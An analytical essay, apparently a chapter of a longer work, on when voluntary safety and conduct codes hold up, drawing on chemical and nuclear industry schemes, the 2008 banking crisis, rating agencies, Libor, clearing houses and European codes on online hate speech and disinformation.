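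Responsible Care obliged manufacturers to check how distributors handled their chemicals. Each manufacturer sent its own inspectors with its own questions, and distributors preferred a single audit that every manufacturer would accept. A distributor that failed an audit could lose its suppliers. Eighteen manufacturers wanted to know more and paid for a deeper inspection. An ordinary audit would confirm that a distributor had a written procedure for unloading hazardous chemicals, while the deeper one described how its workers unloaded the trucks.

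Manufacturers were therefore much firmer with their business partners than with each other. Nash concludes that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on the firms they trade with. In Hardin's terms, the distributor had a valuable continuing relationship with the manufacturer checking on it, whereas people living near a chemical plant had no business with the plant that they could withdraw.

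The nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The institute has a government regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about the institute, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that the institute had twice given the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then made its own inspection, and in one case it ordered the plant to shut down.

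Rees judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The nuclear industry also had the advantage of containing fewer companies. Regulation limited the competition between them, so an operator that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business to one that spent less. The institute's own contribution is hard to measure because, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note, when nearly every company in an industry joins a scheme at once, researchers have no similar outsiders to compare them with. The evidence for the institute's success therefore comes from Rees's detailed history, rather than from data on thousands of plants like the evidence against Responsible Care's pollution promises.

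### The five conditions

The conditions under which keeping a safety promise pays help to explain why one code could do better on accidents than on pollution.

| Condition | Accidents in chemical plants | Pollution from chemical plants | Nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing relationship | Strong, with workers and insurers | Weak, with neighbours who buy nothing | Strong, with the institute and the regulator |
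| Detection | Good: companies must report serious accidents within hours | Partial: companies report their own emissions and set their own targets | Good: the institute inspects |
| Attribution | Easy | Easy for emissions, hard for an illness years later | Easy |
| Cost to the company | High | Low where no law limits the pollutant | High: the regulator can close the plant |
| No advantage to rivals | Mostly met, since many precautions are cheap | Not met, since rivals can avoid the cost | Mostly met, since competition is limited |

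The main problem with pollution was weak incentives rather than detection. Each company had chosen its own target and nobody would punish it for missing one, so the emissions data gave members little reason to act. Because of the government's register, outsiders knew more about chemical companies' emissions than they know about most companies' conduct. King and Lenox remark that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

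The industry's shared reputation didn't give companies enough reason to follow the code, because each member gained most of the code's benefit whether or not it cleaned up its own plants. King and Lenox add another reason by comparing the companies with fishermen who share a fishing ground. If the fishermen catch too much, they run out of fish, so their rules have to protect the fish. Chemical companies were protecting the public's opinion of them, which an association can improve without reducing pollution.

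## Voluntary supervision and reputation in finance

Unlike a polluting chemical company, an investment bank that takes reckless risks first endangers those it deals with every day, such as its shareholders, lenders and staff. Before 2008, many regulators thought these relationships gave financial firms enough reason to be careful without much compulsion. The financial crisis of 2007–2008, in which banks lost huge sums on American home loans, tested that belief.

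### Supervision that banks could leave

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American securities markets. In the early 2000s it had legal power over broker-dealers, the subsidiaries through which investment banks trade securities, but no agency had power over the parent companies. In 2004 the SEC created the voluntary Consolidated Supervised Entities programme to fill this gap. A parent company that joined let the SEC examine the whole group. In return, its broker-dealer could use mathematical models instead of the SEC's standard rule to calculate how much capital, meaning its own money, it had to keep to absorb losses.

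The banks joined to get a more favourable capital rule and to avoid restrictions on their European operations, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). A European Union directive threatened those restrictions unless an American regulator supervised the whole group. The industry's trade association also noted that the plan could reduce the capital its members had to hold, as *SEC rule on broker-dealers must be equivalent to the EU Directive* reported. The banks therefore accepted supervision partly in exchange for being allowed to hold less capital.

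Five banks joined the programme with the SEC as their main supervisor: Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns. Bear Stearns, the smallest, failed first. Two hedge funds it managed collapsed in June 2007 because of losses on risky home loans. In the week of 10 March 2008, rumours spread that it was short of cash, and lenders stopped renewing its short-term loans, even those backed by good collateral. It sold itself to JPMorgan Chase that weekend with financial support from the Federal Reserve.

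Bear Stearns had met the programme's requirements throughout. Its capital stayed above 10% of its risk-weighted assets, and it held far more than the required $5 billion in cash and easily sold securities, with $21 billion in early March.

The SEC required each bank to hold enough cash to survive a year without unsecured loans, but it wrongly assumed that a bank could always borrow against good collateral. By November 2006, Bear Stearns was using a 60-day test that didn't take secured loans for granted, and it was trying to get lenders to commit to them in advance. For more than a year, the bank was passing the SEC's test even though its own planners didn't consider it realistic.

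The supervisors also knew about many of the bank's weaknesses. The SEC Office of Inspector General found that they had seen its holdings of mortgage securities grow beyond its internal limits. They knew that its risk managers sometimes lacked expertise in those securities and worked too close to the traders to be independent. They also knew that the bank borrowed heavily, and it ended up with about $33 of assets for every dollar of shareholders' money. Yet they made no effort to limit the mortgage holdings or the borrowing. The Inspector General's outside expert, economist Albert Kyle, found no evidence that they had pressed the bank to raise more capital before March 2008. They acted as though they had no mandate to do so while its capital ratio was above 10%.

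The programme had only about 25 staff, and the SEC admitted four of the five banks before it had finished inspecting them. The Inspector General did not try to determine what caused the collapse, so these findings show that supervision was poor but do not prove that better supervision would have saved the bank.

The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, drew the broader conclusion that "voluntary regulation does not work". His *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) also confirmed that the programme was ending. He argued that the banks' freedom to leave whenever they liked had weakened the supervisors' authority. By then the SEC had no banks left to supervise under the programme, because Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a takeover, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve.

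Cox had an interest in blaming the law, since the alternative was to blame the agency he ran. Leaving the programme would also have been expensive for a bank, because it would have returned to the stricter capital rule and risked restrictions in Europe. Compulsory supervision had done badly too. In his *Testimony Concerning Turmoil in U.S. Credit Markets* (2008), Cox said that the programme had borrowed its standards from commercial banking "with unfortunate results similar to those experienced in the commercial bank sector". Twelve banks and thrifts under compulsory supervision had failed that year.

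His argument is stronger if it is about the SEC's lack of power rather than the banks' freedom to leave. No law required the parent companies to hold a particular amount of capital or to obey the SEC about borrowing. The SEC's staff could see the danger growing but had little to threaten a bank with if it refused to change. The chemical industry's association had the same problem with members that ignored its code.

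### Lenders who did not protect themselves

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve for more than 18 years, trusted banks' self-interest more than most regulators did. He expected each firm to watch the firms it lent to, because its own money was at stake. In October 2008 he told a congressional committee that people who had relied on lenders to protect their own shareholders, "myself especially", were "in a state of shocked disbelief" (Greenspan (2008), *Testimony of Dr. Alan Greenspan*). PBS News Hour's *Greenspan Calls Financial Crisis a 'Credit Tsunami'* (2008) reported that he admitted the crisis had exposed a flaw in his free-market views.

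The banks' failure is harder for the theory of incentives to explain than pollution is. A chemical company that poisons its neighbours saves its own money at their expense, as the theory predicts. A bank that buys bad mortgages loses its own money, and people who rely on it to avoid ruin are relying on a company's most basic interest, its own survival. If that interest was too weak to keep banks safe, it may not reliably protect anyone else.

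A lender that keeps a $200,000 mortgage loses money if the borrower stops paying. During the boom, lenders instead sold their mortgages to firms that bundled them into securities and sold these to investors around the world. Greenspan's own explanation was that too many of these firms thought they could sell the securities so fast that they never put their shareholders' capital at risk, so they had no incentive to check the loans. They were wrong about the risk. Bear Stearns, for one, still held a large stock of mortgage securities when the market fell.

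Limited liability is another explanation. Suppose a bank has $330 billion of assets, of which $10 billion belongs to its shareholders, and it owes the rest to lenders. It can make a bet with an even chance of gaining $15 billion or losing $30 billion, which loses $7.5 billion on average. But the shareholders can lose only their $10 billion, so they gain $2.5 billion on average, while the lenders lose $20 billion if the bet fails. This is a form of the judgment-proof problem, in which a bank can benefit its shareholders by taking risks that lose money overall.

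Lenders should anticipate this and charge the bank more, which is the surveillance Greenspan had counted on. They eventually did, and by March 2008 a recent ten-year Bear Stearns bond was paying 4.6 percentage points more than government debt. But the bank collapsed that month, so the higher rate was more a result of its trouble than a warning of it.

### What the executives stood to lose

A third explanation is that the managers' interests differed from the company's, as they can when managers collect their rewards before the harm appears. The executives' losses at Bear Stearns and Lehman at first seemed to refute this. Bear Stearns' chairman, who was also its chief executive until January 2008, owned shares worth $963 million at their peak and sold them for $61 million. Lehman's chief executive lost about $931 million on paper. Several commentators concluded that executives who lost so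 much must have made an honest mistake.

*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) adds up what the top five executives at each bank had already taken out. The figures below are in millions of 2009 dollars and exclude salaries.

| 2000–2008 | Bear Stearns | Lehman |
|---|---|---|
| Value of holdings at the start | 798 | 601 |
| Cash bonuses | 327 | 164 |
| Sales of shares and options | 1,106 | 850 |
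| Value left after the collapse | 29 | 0 |
| Net gain | 664 | 413 |

Shareholders who held on lost most of their money, but the executives made large net gains. Neither bank could take back bonuses it had paid for profits that later disappeared. Both made executives wait five years before selling the shares they received as pay. That would restrain a newcomer, but these executives had been there long enough that another batch of old shares became available to sell each year. They therefore had a reason to care about that year's share price as well as the bank's health ten years later.

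Bebchuk and colleagues cautioned that the executives' pay gave them a reason to accept too much risk, but that the figures can't show that it influenced their decisions. The executives still held many shares that they could have sold in 2007, so they clearly didn't expect a collapse.

A wider comparison found little support for the idea that bankers had too little at stake. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) studied 95 banks and measured each chief executive's stake by how much they would gain if the bank's shares rose by 1%. Banks whose chiefs had larger stakes did worse in 2007 and 2008, although they should have done better if such stakes make bankers careful. A stake larger by one standard deviation was associated with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower. Banks that paid larger cash bonuses or more in options did no worse than others.

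The chief executives also mostly kept their shares. Their average loss on them was $31.5 million, and the median was $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the most likely explanation is that these executives took risks they believed were good for shareholders and turned out to be wrong.

The two studies can be reconciled because one measures money that executives had already taken out and the other measures the stakes they still had at the end of 2006. An executive could be rich from past sales and still have a fortune to lose. The larger study doesn't prove that big stakes caused bad results, because a bank that had boomed on mortgages would have had a high share price, and so a chief executive with a valuable stake. Fahlenbrach and Stulz adjusted for several differences between banks, but this explanation is hard to rule out. On balance, divided interests may have made matters worse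 at Bear Stearns and Lehman, but they don't explain why banks in general failed to protect themselves.

Error probably explains more. Greenspan said that banks' risk models mostly used data from the previous two decades, which were good years. A manager who thinks a disaster is nearly impossible will ignore it, however much he would lose. Competition also discouraged managers from acting on doubts. Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that chief executives might have feared for their jobs if their banks had not grown as fast as investors wanted. A company's incentives therefore protect people only from dangers that its managers believe in, which is a serious limit when a technology is new and has caused no disaster yet.

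Tying managers' interests more closely to those of shareholders also doesn't help the public if the shareholders gain from the risk. Fahlenbrach and Stulz mention earlier research suggesting that doing so could make the whole financial system less stable.

### Rating agencies

Many investors relied on credit rating agencies instead of examining the mortgage securities themselves. These agencies grade the chance that a borrower or a security will fail to pay, and the top grade is AAA. The three main agencies are Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. The issuer, the company that sells the security, usually pays for the rating and prefers a high one.

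The agencies answered that inflating a rating would be foolish, because nobody would pay for ratings that weren't believed. This is Klein and Leffler's argument about washing machines applied to opinions. But the agency's continuing relationship is with the issuer, while investors are the ones who rely on its ratings. Most investors pay the agency nothing, so they have no business to withdraw.

*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models the agencies' argument and finds that it holds only if an agency earns enough of its income from sources other than complex products such as mortgage securities. If complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates ratings every time because it can profit more from investors' trust.

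A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the source of income matters. An agency earns $100 million a year. If it is lax, there is a 5% chance each year that a product it rated highly will fail and put it out of business. If it is strict, it must turn away half the complex products. It values a dollar next year at 90 cents today.

| Share of income from complex products | Value today of being strict | Value today of being lax |
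|---|---|---|
| 10% | $950 million | $690 million |
| 80% | $600 million | $690 million |

Strictness costs the agency $5 million a year when complex products are a sideline, and it protects a business worth far more. If those products bring in 80% of its income, strictness costs $40 million a year, and the agency does better by being lax until something goes wrong.

Over the eight years before the paper appeared, the three agencies gave AAA ratings to a growing share of subprime mortgage securities, which bundle loans to people with poor credit. Mathis and colleagues found this increase even after allowing for other factors, as their model predicts. But analysts who sincerely believed that house prices would keep rising might have given similar ratings, so the trend alone can't show whether greed or error caused it.

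Reputation constrains a rating agency even less when the product is new. An agency with a good record on ordinary company bonds has no record on mortgage securities, so it has no reputation for rating them that it could lose. Investors may reasonably assume that it rates the new securities with the same care, and by the time they learn otherwise, the agency has collected several years of fees.

Cole and Cooley (2014) are more optimistic. In *Rating Agencies*, they argue that reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments, even if issuers pay for them. Their result describes an equilibrium, in which everyone's behaviour has adjusted to everyone else's, so it probably fits the old market for company bonds better than a market that grew enormously in a few years.

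Caring about one's reputation is also different from caring about accuracy, as VoxEU's *Do reputational concerns lead to reliable ratings?* points out. An analyst who privately doubts a popular security risks looking incompetent if she marks it down and is wrong. If she goes along with everyone else and the security fails, many others will have made the same mistake.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch grew into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P, the two older agencies' ratings rose, corresponded less closely to the interest rates investors demanded, and became worse at predicting default. Legislators and regulators had for years called for more competition among rating agencies, the usual remedy for a business that serves its customers badly. The changes in ratings are what one would expect if an issuer could threaten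 to take its business elsewhere. Klein and Leffler's model offers another reason, since competition reduces the future profits that make a good reputation worth protecting.

The finding is contested. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that already differed from others. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, accounted for such differences and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* covers ratings of government debt from 2000 to 2016. Ratings from S&P and Moody's were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. Pressure from regulators weakened the agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business. Competition may therefore do harm in some markets and not others, but none of these studies suggests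 that it reliably makes raters stricter.

### Libor

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or Libor, shows how reputation fails when nobody can tell a false statement from a true one. Interest payments on loans and other contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on it. Every working day, each bank on a panel of large banks estimated what it would have to pay to borrow from other banks. When the panel had 16 banks, the organisers dropped the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the other eight.

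If one bank raised its estimate by 0.04 of a percentage point, the average could rise by up to 0.005 of a point. A trader whose three-month contracts covered $100 billion could gain $1.25 million from that rise. The bank's estimate was public, but outsiders couldn't prove it was false, because it was only an opinion about a loan the bank might not have taken.

From at least 2005, traders at Barclays asked colleagues to adjust the bank's Libor estimates in their favour. During the financial crisis, Barclays also gave low estimates to avoid looking short of money. Investigators proved the abuse mainly from the bank's own messages, and in 2012 Barclays paid American and British authorities about $450 million. Other banks later paid billions more. The fines came years after the gains and depended on people having put their requests in writing. Regulators have since replaced Libor with rates based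 on actual transactions.

### Clearing houses

Some financial firms police each other successfully. When two banks agree to a trade that will last for years, each risks the other failing before it ends. A clearing house solves this by buying from the seller and selling to the buyer. If one bank fails, the clearing house still has to pay the other.

The clearing house protects itself with deposits, which members must top up, usually daily, as market prices move against them. Members also pay into a common fund. If a member fails, the clearing house uses that member's deposit first, then that member's share of the fund, then usually some of the clearing house's own money, and finally the other members' shares. Suppose 11 members have each paid $100 million into the fund, and one fails owing $600 million more than its deposit covers. If the clearing house puts in nothing, the failed member's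 share covers the first $100 million, and the other ten members lose $50 million each.

Each member therefore has a strong reason to insist on adequate deposits from the others and to keep weak firms out. The arrangement faced a severe test in September 2008, when Lehman failed with about $9 trillion of interest-rate contracts at the London clearing house LCH.Clearnet. Other members lent traders to help wind the contracts down, and Lehman's own deposit covered the losses, so the surviving members paid nothing.

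The safeguard doesn't always work well. In 2018 a single Norwegian electricity trader defaulted at Nasdaq's clearing house in Sweden, and the other members lost about €107 million from the common fund. They had a reason to check that his deposit was big enough, but they left most of the checking to the clearing house.

Chemical companies also shared losses, but only to their reputation. Clearing-house members share a debt of a known size, which public relations can't reduce. Their clearing house can also see each member's position every day, demand more money immediately and expel a firm that doesn't pay. Shared losses make firms police each other only if the firms also have the information and power to do it, and the chemical association had little of either.

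Clearing house members still have little reason to insure against losses that fall on others. If a large clearing house failed, the damage to the wider economy could be far greater than everything in its fund.

### The five conditions

| Condition | Bear Stearns and the SEC | Mortgage lending | Rating agencies | Libor | Clearing houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing relationship | Strong, with lenders | Weak once a lender sold the loan | Strong with issuers, weak with investors | Weak with most users of the rate | Strong: members trade daily |
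| Detection | Good: supervisors saw the warning signs | Poor while house prices rose | Poor until securities failed | Very poor | Good: daily prices |
| Attribution | Easy | Hard: loans passed through several firms | Easy, but error was an excuse | Easy once investigators had messages | Easy |
| Cost to the company | Nothing, then ruin | High, but late | Low while fees grew | Low until 2012 | Early and certain |
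| No advantage to rivals | Not met | Not met | Disputed | Little affected | Mostly met: one set of rules |

Bear Stearns and the clearing-house members had similar scores for detection and attribution, and both stood to lose a great deal, but the members faced the cost of added risk sooner. A clearing-house member that takes on more risk has to pay a larger deposit the next day, while it can still change course. Bear Stearns paid its supervisors nothing extra as its mortgage holdings grew, and then it lost almost everything in a week. Managers can't ignore a deposit due the next day, whereas they can persuade themselves that a distant catastrophe won't happen.

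### What replaced the voluntary arrangements

After the crisis, governments mostly replaced voluntary arrangements with compulsory ones. The main American reform, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, required large banks to be supervised as whole groups. It also required standard swaps, contracts in which firms exchange streams of payments, to go through clearing houses. Cox had told the Senate in 2008 that nobody regulated the $58 trillion market in credit default swaps, a kind of swap that pays out when a borrower defaults. Clearing houses, the most successful form of mutual policing, now answer to regulators themselves.

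Other reforms exposed decision-makers more directly to the financial consequences of bad decisions. Greenspan had recommended that firms selling mortgage securities keep a meaningful part of them, and Dodd-Frank required them to keep 5% of the risk, although regulators later exempted many ordinary home loans. Shareholders gained an advisory vote on executives' pay. In 2022 the SEC required listed companies to recover bonuses paid on the basis of accounting errors. That rule would probably not have affected the bonuses at Bear Stearns and Lehman, because it applies when a company corrects its accounts, not when real profits turn into losses.

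The rating agencies changed least. The SEC now has a dedicated office that examines them every year, and investors can sue them somewhat more easily, but issuers still pay for most ratings. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet had proposed changing who pays by putting a trading platform between the issuer and the agency, but governments have not widely adopted this.

The Basel III international capital rules addressed several weaknesses that Bear Stearns had exposed. Banks must now be able to survive a 30-day crisis in which they also lose some of their secured funding. The rules limit total borrowing too, but the international minimum is capital of 3% of a bank's exposures, which allows exposures of about 33 times capital. That is close to Bear Stearns' ratio, though the new measure defines capital more strictly and includes more kinds of risk.

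Compulsory rules can also put banks in strict countries at a disadvantage to rivals in lenient ones. Basel III was meant to prevent this by giving international banks broadly similar rules and so a "level playing field", writes Michaud (2026) in *Resilience and reliability guiding Basel III implementation*. But the rules now differ between the United States, Britain and the European Union, according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* (2026). In March 2026 American regulators proposed a substantial revision of their version, which critics considered too complex and stricter than the international standard required.

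## Voluntary content moderation on social media

Social media users, like investors who relied on credit ratings before 2008, depend on a service that someone else pays for. Facebook, YouTube and X charge most people nothing and earn the vast majority of their revenue from advertisers. They also promise to moderate content by removing threats, hatred and dangerous falsehoods. Companies made such promises long before any government threatened them. Friendster, an early social network, banned the promotion of hatred in 2003.

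### Who pays and who gets hurt

A car maker that advertises on Facebook every month has the kind of relationship that Hardin had in mind. It wants to reach buyers without its ads appearing next to repulsive content, and it can move its budget to another platform if it's unhappy, so Facebook has its own reason to keep the ads away from such content.

Facebook earns money when users look at advertisements, so it has an incentive to keep them on the site whether or not they are glad they came. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán et al., 2025) describes a user who dislikes toxic posts but can't resist reading the arguments below them. Showing her more of these posts keeps her on the site longer and makes her worse off.

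Other victims may not use the platform at all, such as a family attacked by a crowd because of a false rumour in a local group. There is evidence that moderation affects violence offline. After a German law, NetzDG, pushed platforms to remove more illegal posts, hate crimes fell in the places most exposed to online hatred, according to ProMarket's *The Economics of Content Moderation on Social Media* (2022).

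The companies have paid little for such harm. In the United States, a 1996 law known as Section 230 protects them from most lawsuits over what their users post. By 2022, Facebook had paid only €2 million in fines under the German law.

Competition may not help users either. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) models rival platforms whose users partly ignore the harm that posts do them. In the model, both platforms gain by amplifying harmful posts, and they may show more of these posts when users leave the dominant platform. Competition may also have worsened the ratings issued by Moody's and S&P when Fitch became a serious rival.

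### Whether safer feeds pay

If hiding toxic posts made people use a platform more, companies would hide them even without promising to. In 2022, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested whether it does, without the platforms' help. They recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter (now X), to install a browser extension that recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks of only recording, the extension also hid toxic posts and comments from 391 of them, chosen at random, for six weeks.

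The extension used an algorithm to estimate what share of people would call each post toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. It hid any post for which the estimate was above 0.3, or about three people in ten. This removed roughly 7% of what the platforms tried to show, usually within half a second, and the next posts moved up to fill the gap. The researchers didn't tell participants that the study was about toxicity, and the platforms couldn't tell that the posts had been hidden.

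| Effect of hiding toxic posts | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | −9.2% | No clear change | −6.8% |
| Advertisements offered | −27% | −6% | Not measured |
| Toxicity of users' own posts | −30% | −25% | No clear change |

Participants also clicked on fewer advertisements. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day (22%) on other sites, mostly on rival social media such as Reddit. A platform that did the same would therefore lose advertising and send some users to competitors. Its users would also become politer, but much of that benefit would go to the people they wrote to.

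The lost advertising was estimated at about $440 for the whole sample, which is small because the sample covers a few hundred people's desktop browsing for six weeks. If Facebook lost 27% of its advertisements everywhere, it would lose about a quarter of its revenue unless prices rose.

The experiment can't show that this would happen. The participants were heavy desktop users, and Democrats were overrepresented among them. Six weeks is also too short to tell whether people would keep using a more pleasant site for years. The effect on Twitter's advertisements was only weakly significant. The fall in overall engagement across the three platforms was also only weakly significant under a more cautious statistical method, although the fall on Facebook was more robust.

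A separate survey experiment with 4,120 people suggests why toxic posts hold attention. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, apparently out of curiosity. There was also some evidence that people would want more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one, which suggests they were clicking on things they would rather not have seen.

Kalra (2025) found a much larger trade-off on an Indian platform similar to TikTok. In an experiment with 8 million users, replacing the ranking algorithm with randomly chosen posts cut people's exposure to toxic content by 27%, but they used the platform 35% less. Random posts are also duller, so the drop in use can't be attributed to the reduction in toxic content alone.

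Rafael Jiménez Durán, one of the researchers behind the browser experiment, also found evidence on the other side. He collected 6,000 hateful tweets and reported a random half of them to Twitter, which made the company more likely to act against the users who posted them. When the reported tweets were replies to other users, the people under attack spent 13% more time on Twitter, about 13 minutes a week. The users who posted the reported tweets didn't use Twitter less.

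Both results can be true. A user who is attacked may leave, so protecting her keeps a user, while a bystander may stay to watch. A company that moderated only for profit would remove abuse that drives people away and leave up abuse that entertains others.

Being trusted to moderate may also be worth very little to a platform. Jiménez Durán told half of 3,000 Twitter users that the company moderated a lot and the other half that it moderated little. Both groups valued the service at about $33 a week. Nearly all had overestimated how likely Twitter was to act on hate speech. If so, V is small in the formula for when a promise is in a company's interest, and it would not shrink much if the company were caught moderating less than people thought.

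### Europe's code on hate speech

In May 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed a code of conduct with the European Commission, the European Union's executive. They promised to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and remove what they found to be illegal. European countries already banned public incitement to violence or hatred, so the companies were mainly promising to act quickly on existing law.

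The Commission left the checking to outsiders, mostly anti-racism and similar campaign groups. For about six weeks at a time, they reported posts while posing as ordinary users. If a company ignored a report, they tried again through channels reserved for trusted organisations. In the first round, 12 groups made 600 reports (European Commission, 2016). In the latest round, 41 groups and public bodies made 3,356 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct*, 2026).

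| Results published | Reported posts removed | Reports reviewed within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 28% | 40% |
| June 2017 | 59% | 51% |
| January 2018 | 70% | 82% |
| February 2019 | 72% | 89% |
| June 2020 | 71% | 90% |
| October 2021 | 62.5% | 81% |
| November 2022 | 63.6% | 64% |
| April 2026 (new method) | 60.6% | 58% |

Removal rates varied widely around the averages. In the 2022 round, YouTube removed 90.4% of reported posts and Twitter 45.4%, according to the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022). Across the platforms, 30% of the reported posts that called for murder or violence against a group stayed up. Removing every reported post wouldn't necessarily be right, though, because companies sometimes disagreed that a post was illegal, as Facebook did in 15.5% of cases.

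The companies improved a great deal at first. Removals more than doubled within a year, and by 2019 Facebook had about 15,000 people reviewing content worldwide, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Conduct on Hate Speech on line* (2019). But the code wasn't the only pressure on them. Germany passed its own law in 2017 with fines of up to €50 million, and the Commission was warning that it might legislate too.

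The companies could also often tell when someone was testing them. For *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, Michalon (2025) surveyed and interviewed the groups that ran the tests. The Commission told the companies roughly when the tests would happen but not the exact dates, and the companies could notice an unusual pattern of reports. One interviewee said that at the companies' European headquarters, "No one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" during the tests. A Commission official accepted that the companies probably knew about the tests but doubted that this changed their behaviour.

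From 2018, the groups ran their own unannounced tests. With few exceptions, the companies removed a larger share of posts within 24 hours during official tests than during unannounced ones. In one unannounced test, the companies assessed 98% of reports from Estonia and Slovakia but only 2% of those from Romania. During continuous monitoring in 2023 and 2024, most companies fell well short of their commitments.

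The groups campaign against hate speech, so they had some reason to look for failures. Michalon points out that the Commission and the companies had the opposite interest, because both wanted the code to look effective. One of the Commission's own findings supports the groups. In 2022, the companies' removal rate was 25.4 percentage points higher for posts reported through trusted channels than for posts reported by ordinary users, up from 13.5 points a year earlier.

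In January 2025 the European Commission endorsed a revised version of the code under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. The largest signatories must have independent auditors check every year whether they are complying with the code. The Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) warns that its results cannot be compared with earlier rounds because the method changed. Every company tested except X disputed a significant share of the reports or classed them as errors, partly because the groups submitting them had used the wrong channels.

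INACH coordinated the checking, and its *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026) found that TikTok removed 62% of the posts that ordinary users reported, Facebook 60%, X 53%, Instagram 39% and YouTube 27%. The network considered these results better than those of its previous round. It also found that X and YouTube sometimes hid a post only in the country where someone had complained, which limits the company's legal risk but leaves the post up everywhere else. The platforms removed nothing in Maltese, a language with few speakers and so few customers.

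### The disinformation code

A second European code, from 2018, covers disinformation, which is false or misleading content that people spread to deceive. Much of this content is legal, so few laws backed the code at first. The companies agreed to a stronger version in 2022.

X withdrew from the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in May 2023. According to eucrim's *Signatories and Commission Assess Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation*, Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, replied that fighting disinformation would become a legal duty under the DSA that August. The code gave him nothing to threaten X with, and the SEC had had similarly little leverage over Bear Stearns.

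The code became part of the DSA framework on 1 July 2025. Signing is still voluntary, but the European Commission may treat full compliance as a suitable way for a large platform to reduce the risks it creates, and yearly auditors must check that compliance. A platform that doesn't sign has to show that it reduces those risks another way. The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide revenue.

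In early 2025, platforms including Google, Microsoft, Meta and TikTok responded by dropping 31% of the commitments they had accepted under the code, with major cuts to fact-checking, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*.

The formula for when keeping a promise is profitable assumes that the promise stays in place. A company can also avoid a penalty for breaking promises by withdrawing them before the penalty applies. The promises that remain are more believable, but there are fewer of them. A government that wants to penalize companies for breaking voluntary commitments would therefore do better to set minimum commitments in law first.

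### Two companies change course

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would stop paying outside organisations to check facts on Facebook and Instagram in America. Users would write corrective notes instead. Meta also loosened its rules on hateful posts about subjects such as immigration and gender, and moved moderation staff from California to Texas.

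Zuckerberg said that the fact-checkers had been politically biased and that Meta had been removing too much. The second complaint had some basis. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes. In early 2019, Facebook restored 130,000 posts that it had removed as hate speech, after 1.1 million appeals.

Meta's moderation mistakes weren't new, but the political situation had changed. Donald Trump, who had threatened to imprison Zuckerberg, was about to become president again. When a reporter asked Trump whether Meta was responding to his threats, he said, "Probably." That month Meta also agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over its 2021 suspension of his accounts.

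Meta faced a possible penalty for keeping its promise, which has the same effect on incentives as a larger gain from breaking it. Anyone who knew about the threats could have predicted the direction of the change, though perhaps not its speed. The theory was less useful for the original promise. Many people took Meta's fact-checking as a sign of its values, although it began after the 2016 election under pressure from the opposite political side.

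When Meta made the announcement, it kept its fact-checkers outside the United States. The data site Voronoi noted that Meta also signed the revised European hate-speech code that month. The same managers made different promises in places with different laws, though the comparison is imperfect because Meta was also reducing its commitments under the European disinformation code.

The change doesn't seem to have hurt Meta's business much. Its revenue rose 22% in 2025, to about $201 billion. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that the prevalence of harmful content was steady in most areas, and that violent and graphic content fell from about 0.2% to about 0.15% of what people saw on Facebook. But Meta measures prevalence against its own rules, so if it stops counting some insults as violations, the figure can stay the same while people see more of them.

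X, formerly Twitter, is a harder case for the theory. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and dismissed most of its staff. Australia's online safety regulator later reported that the company had cut its trust and safety staff by about a third and its safety engineers by 80%, and had restored thousands of banned accounts. Advertisers left, and in July 2023 Musk said advertising revenue had fallen by about half.

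A company that cared only about money would probably have reversed course, but Musk told the departing advertisers, in cruder words, to go away. Outsiders could reasonably expect Twitter's dependence on large brands to make it moderate content until someone with other aims, and enough money to pursue them at a loss, bought the company. Weeks after the sale, the Commission published an agreement, which Twitter had proposed, on closer work with the monitoring groups.

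X did stay in the hate-speech code, though, a commitment backed by national law in every EU country. In INACH's figures, it removed more of the posts reported by ordinary users than Instagram or YouTube did.

### Advertisers as enforcers

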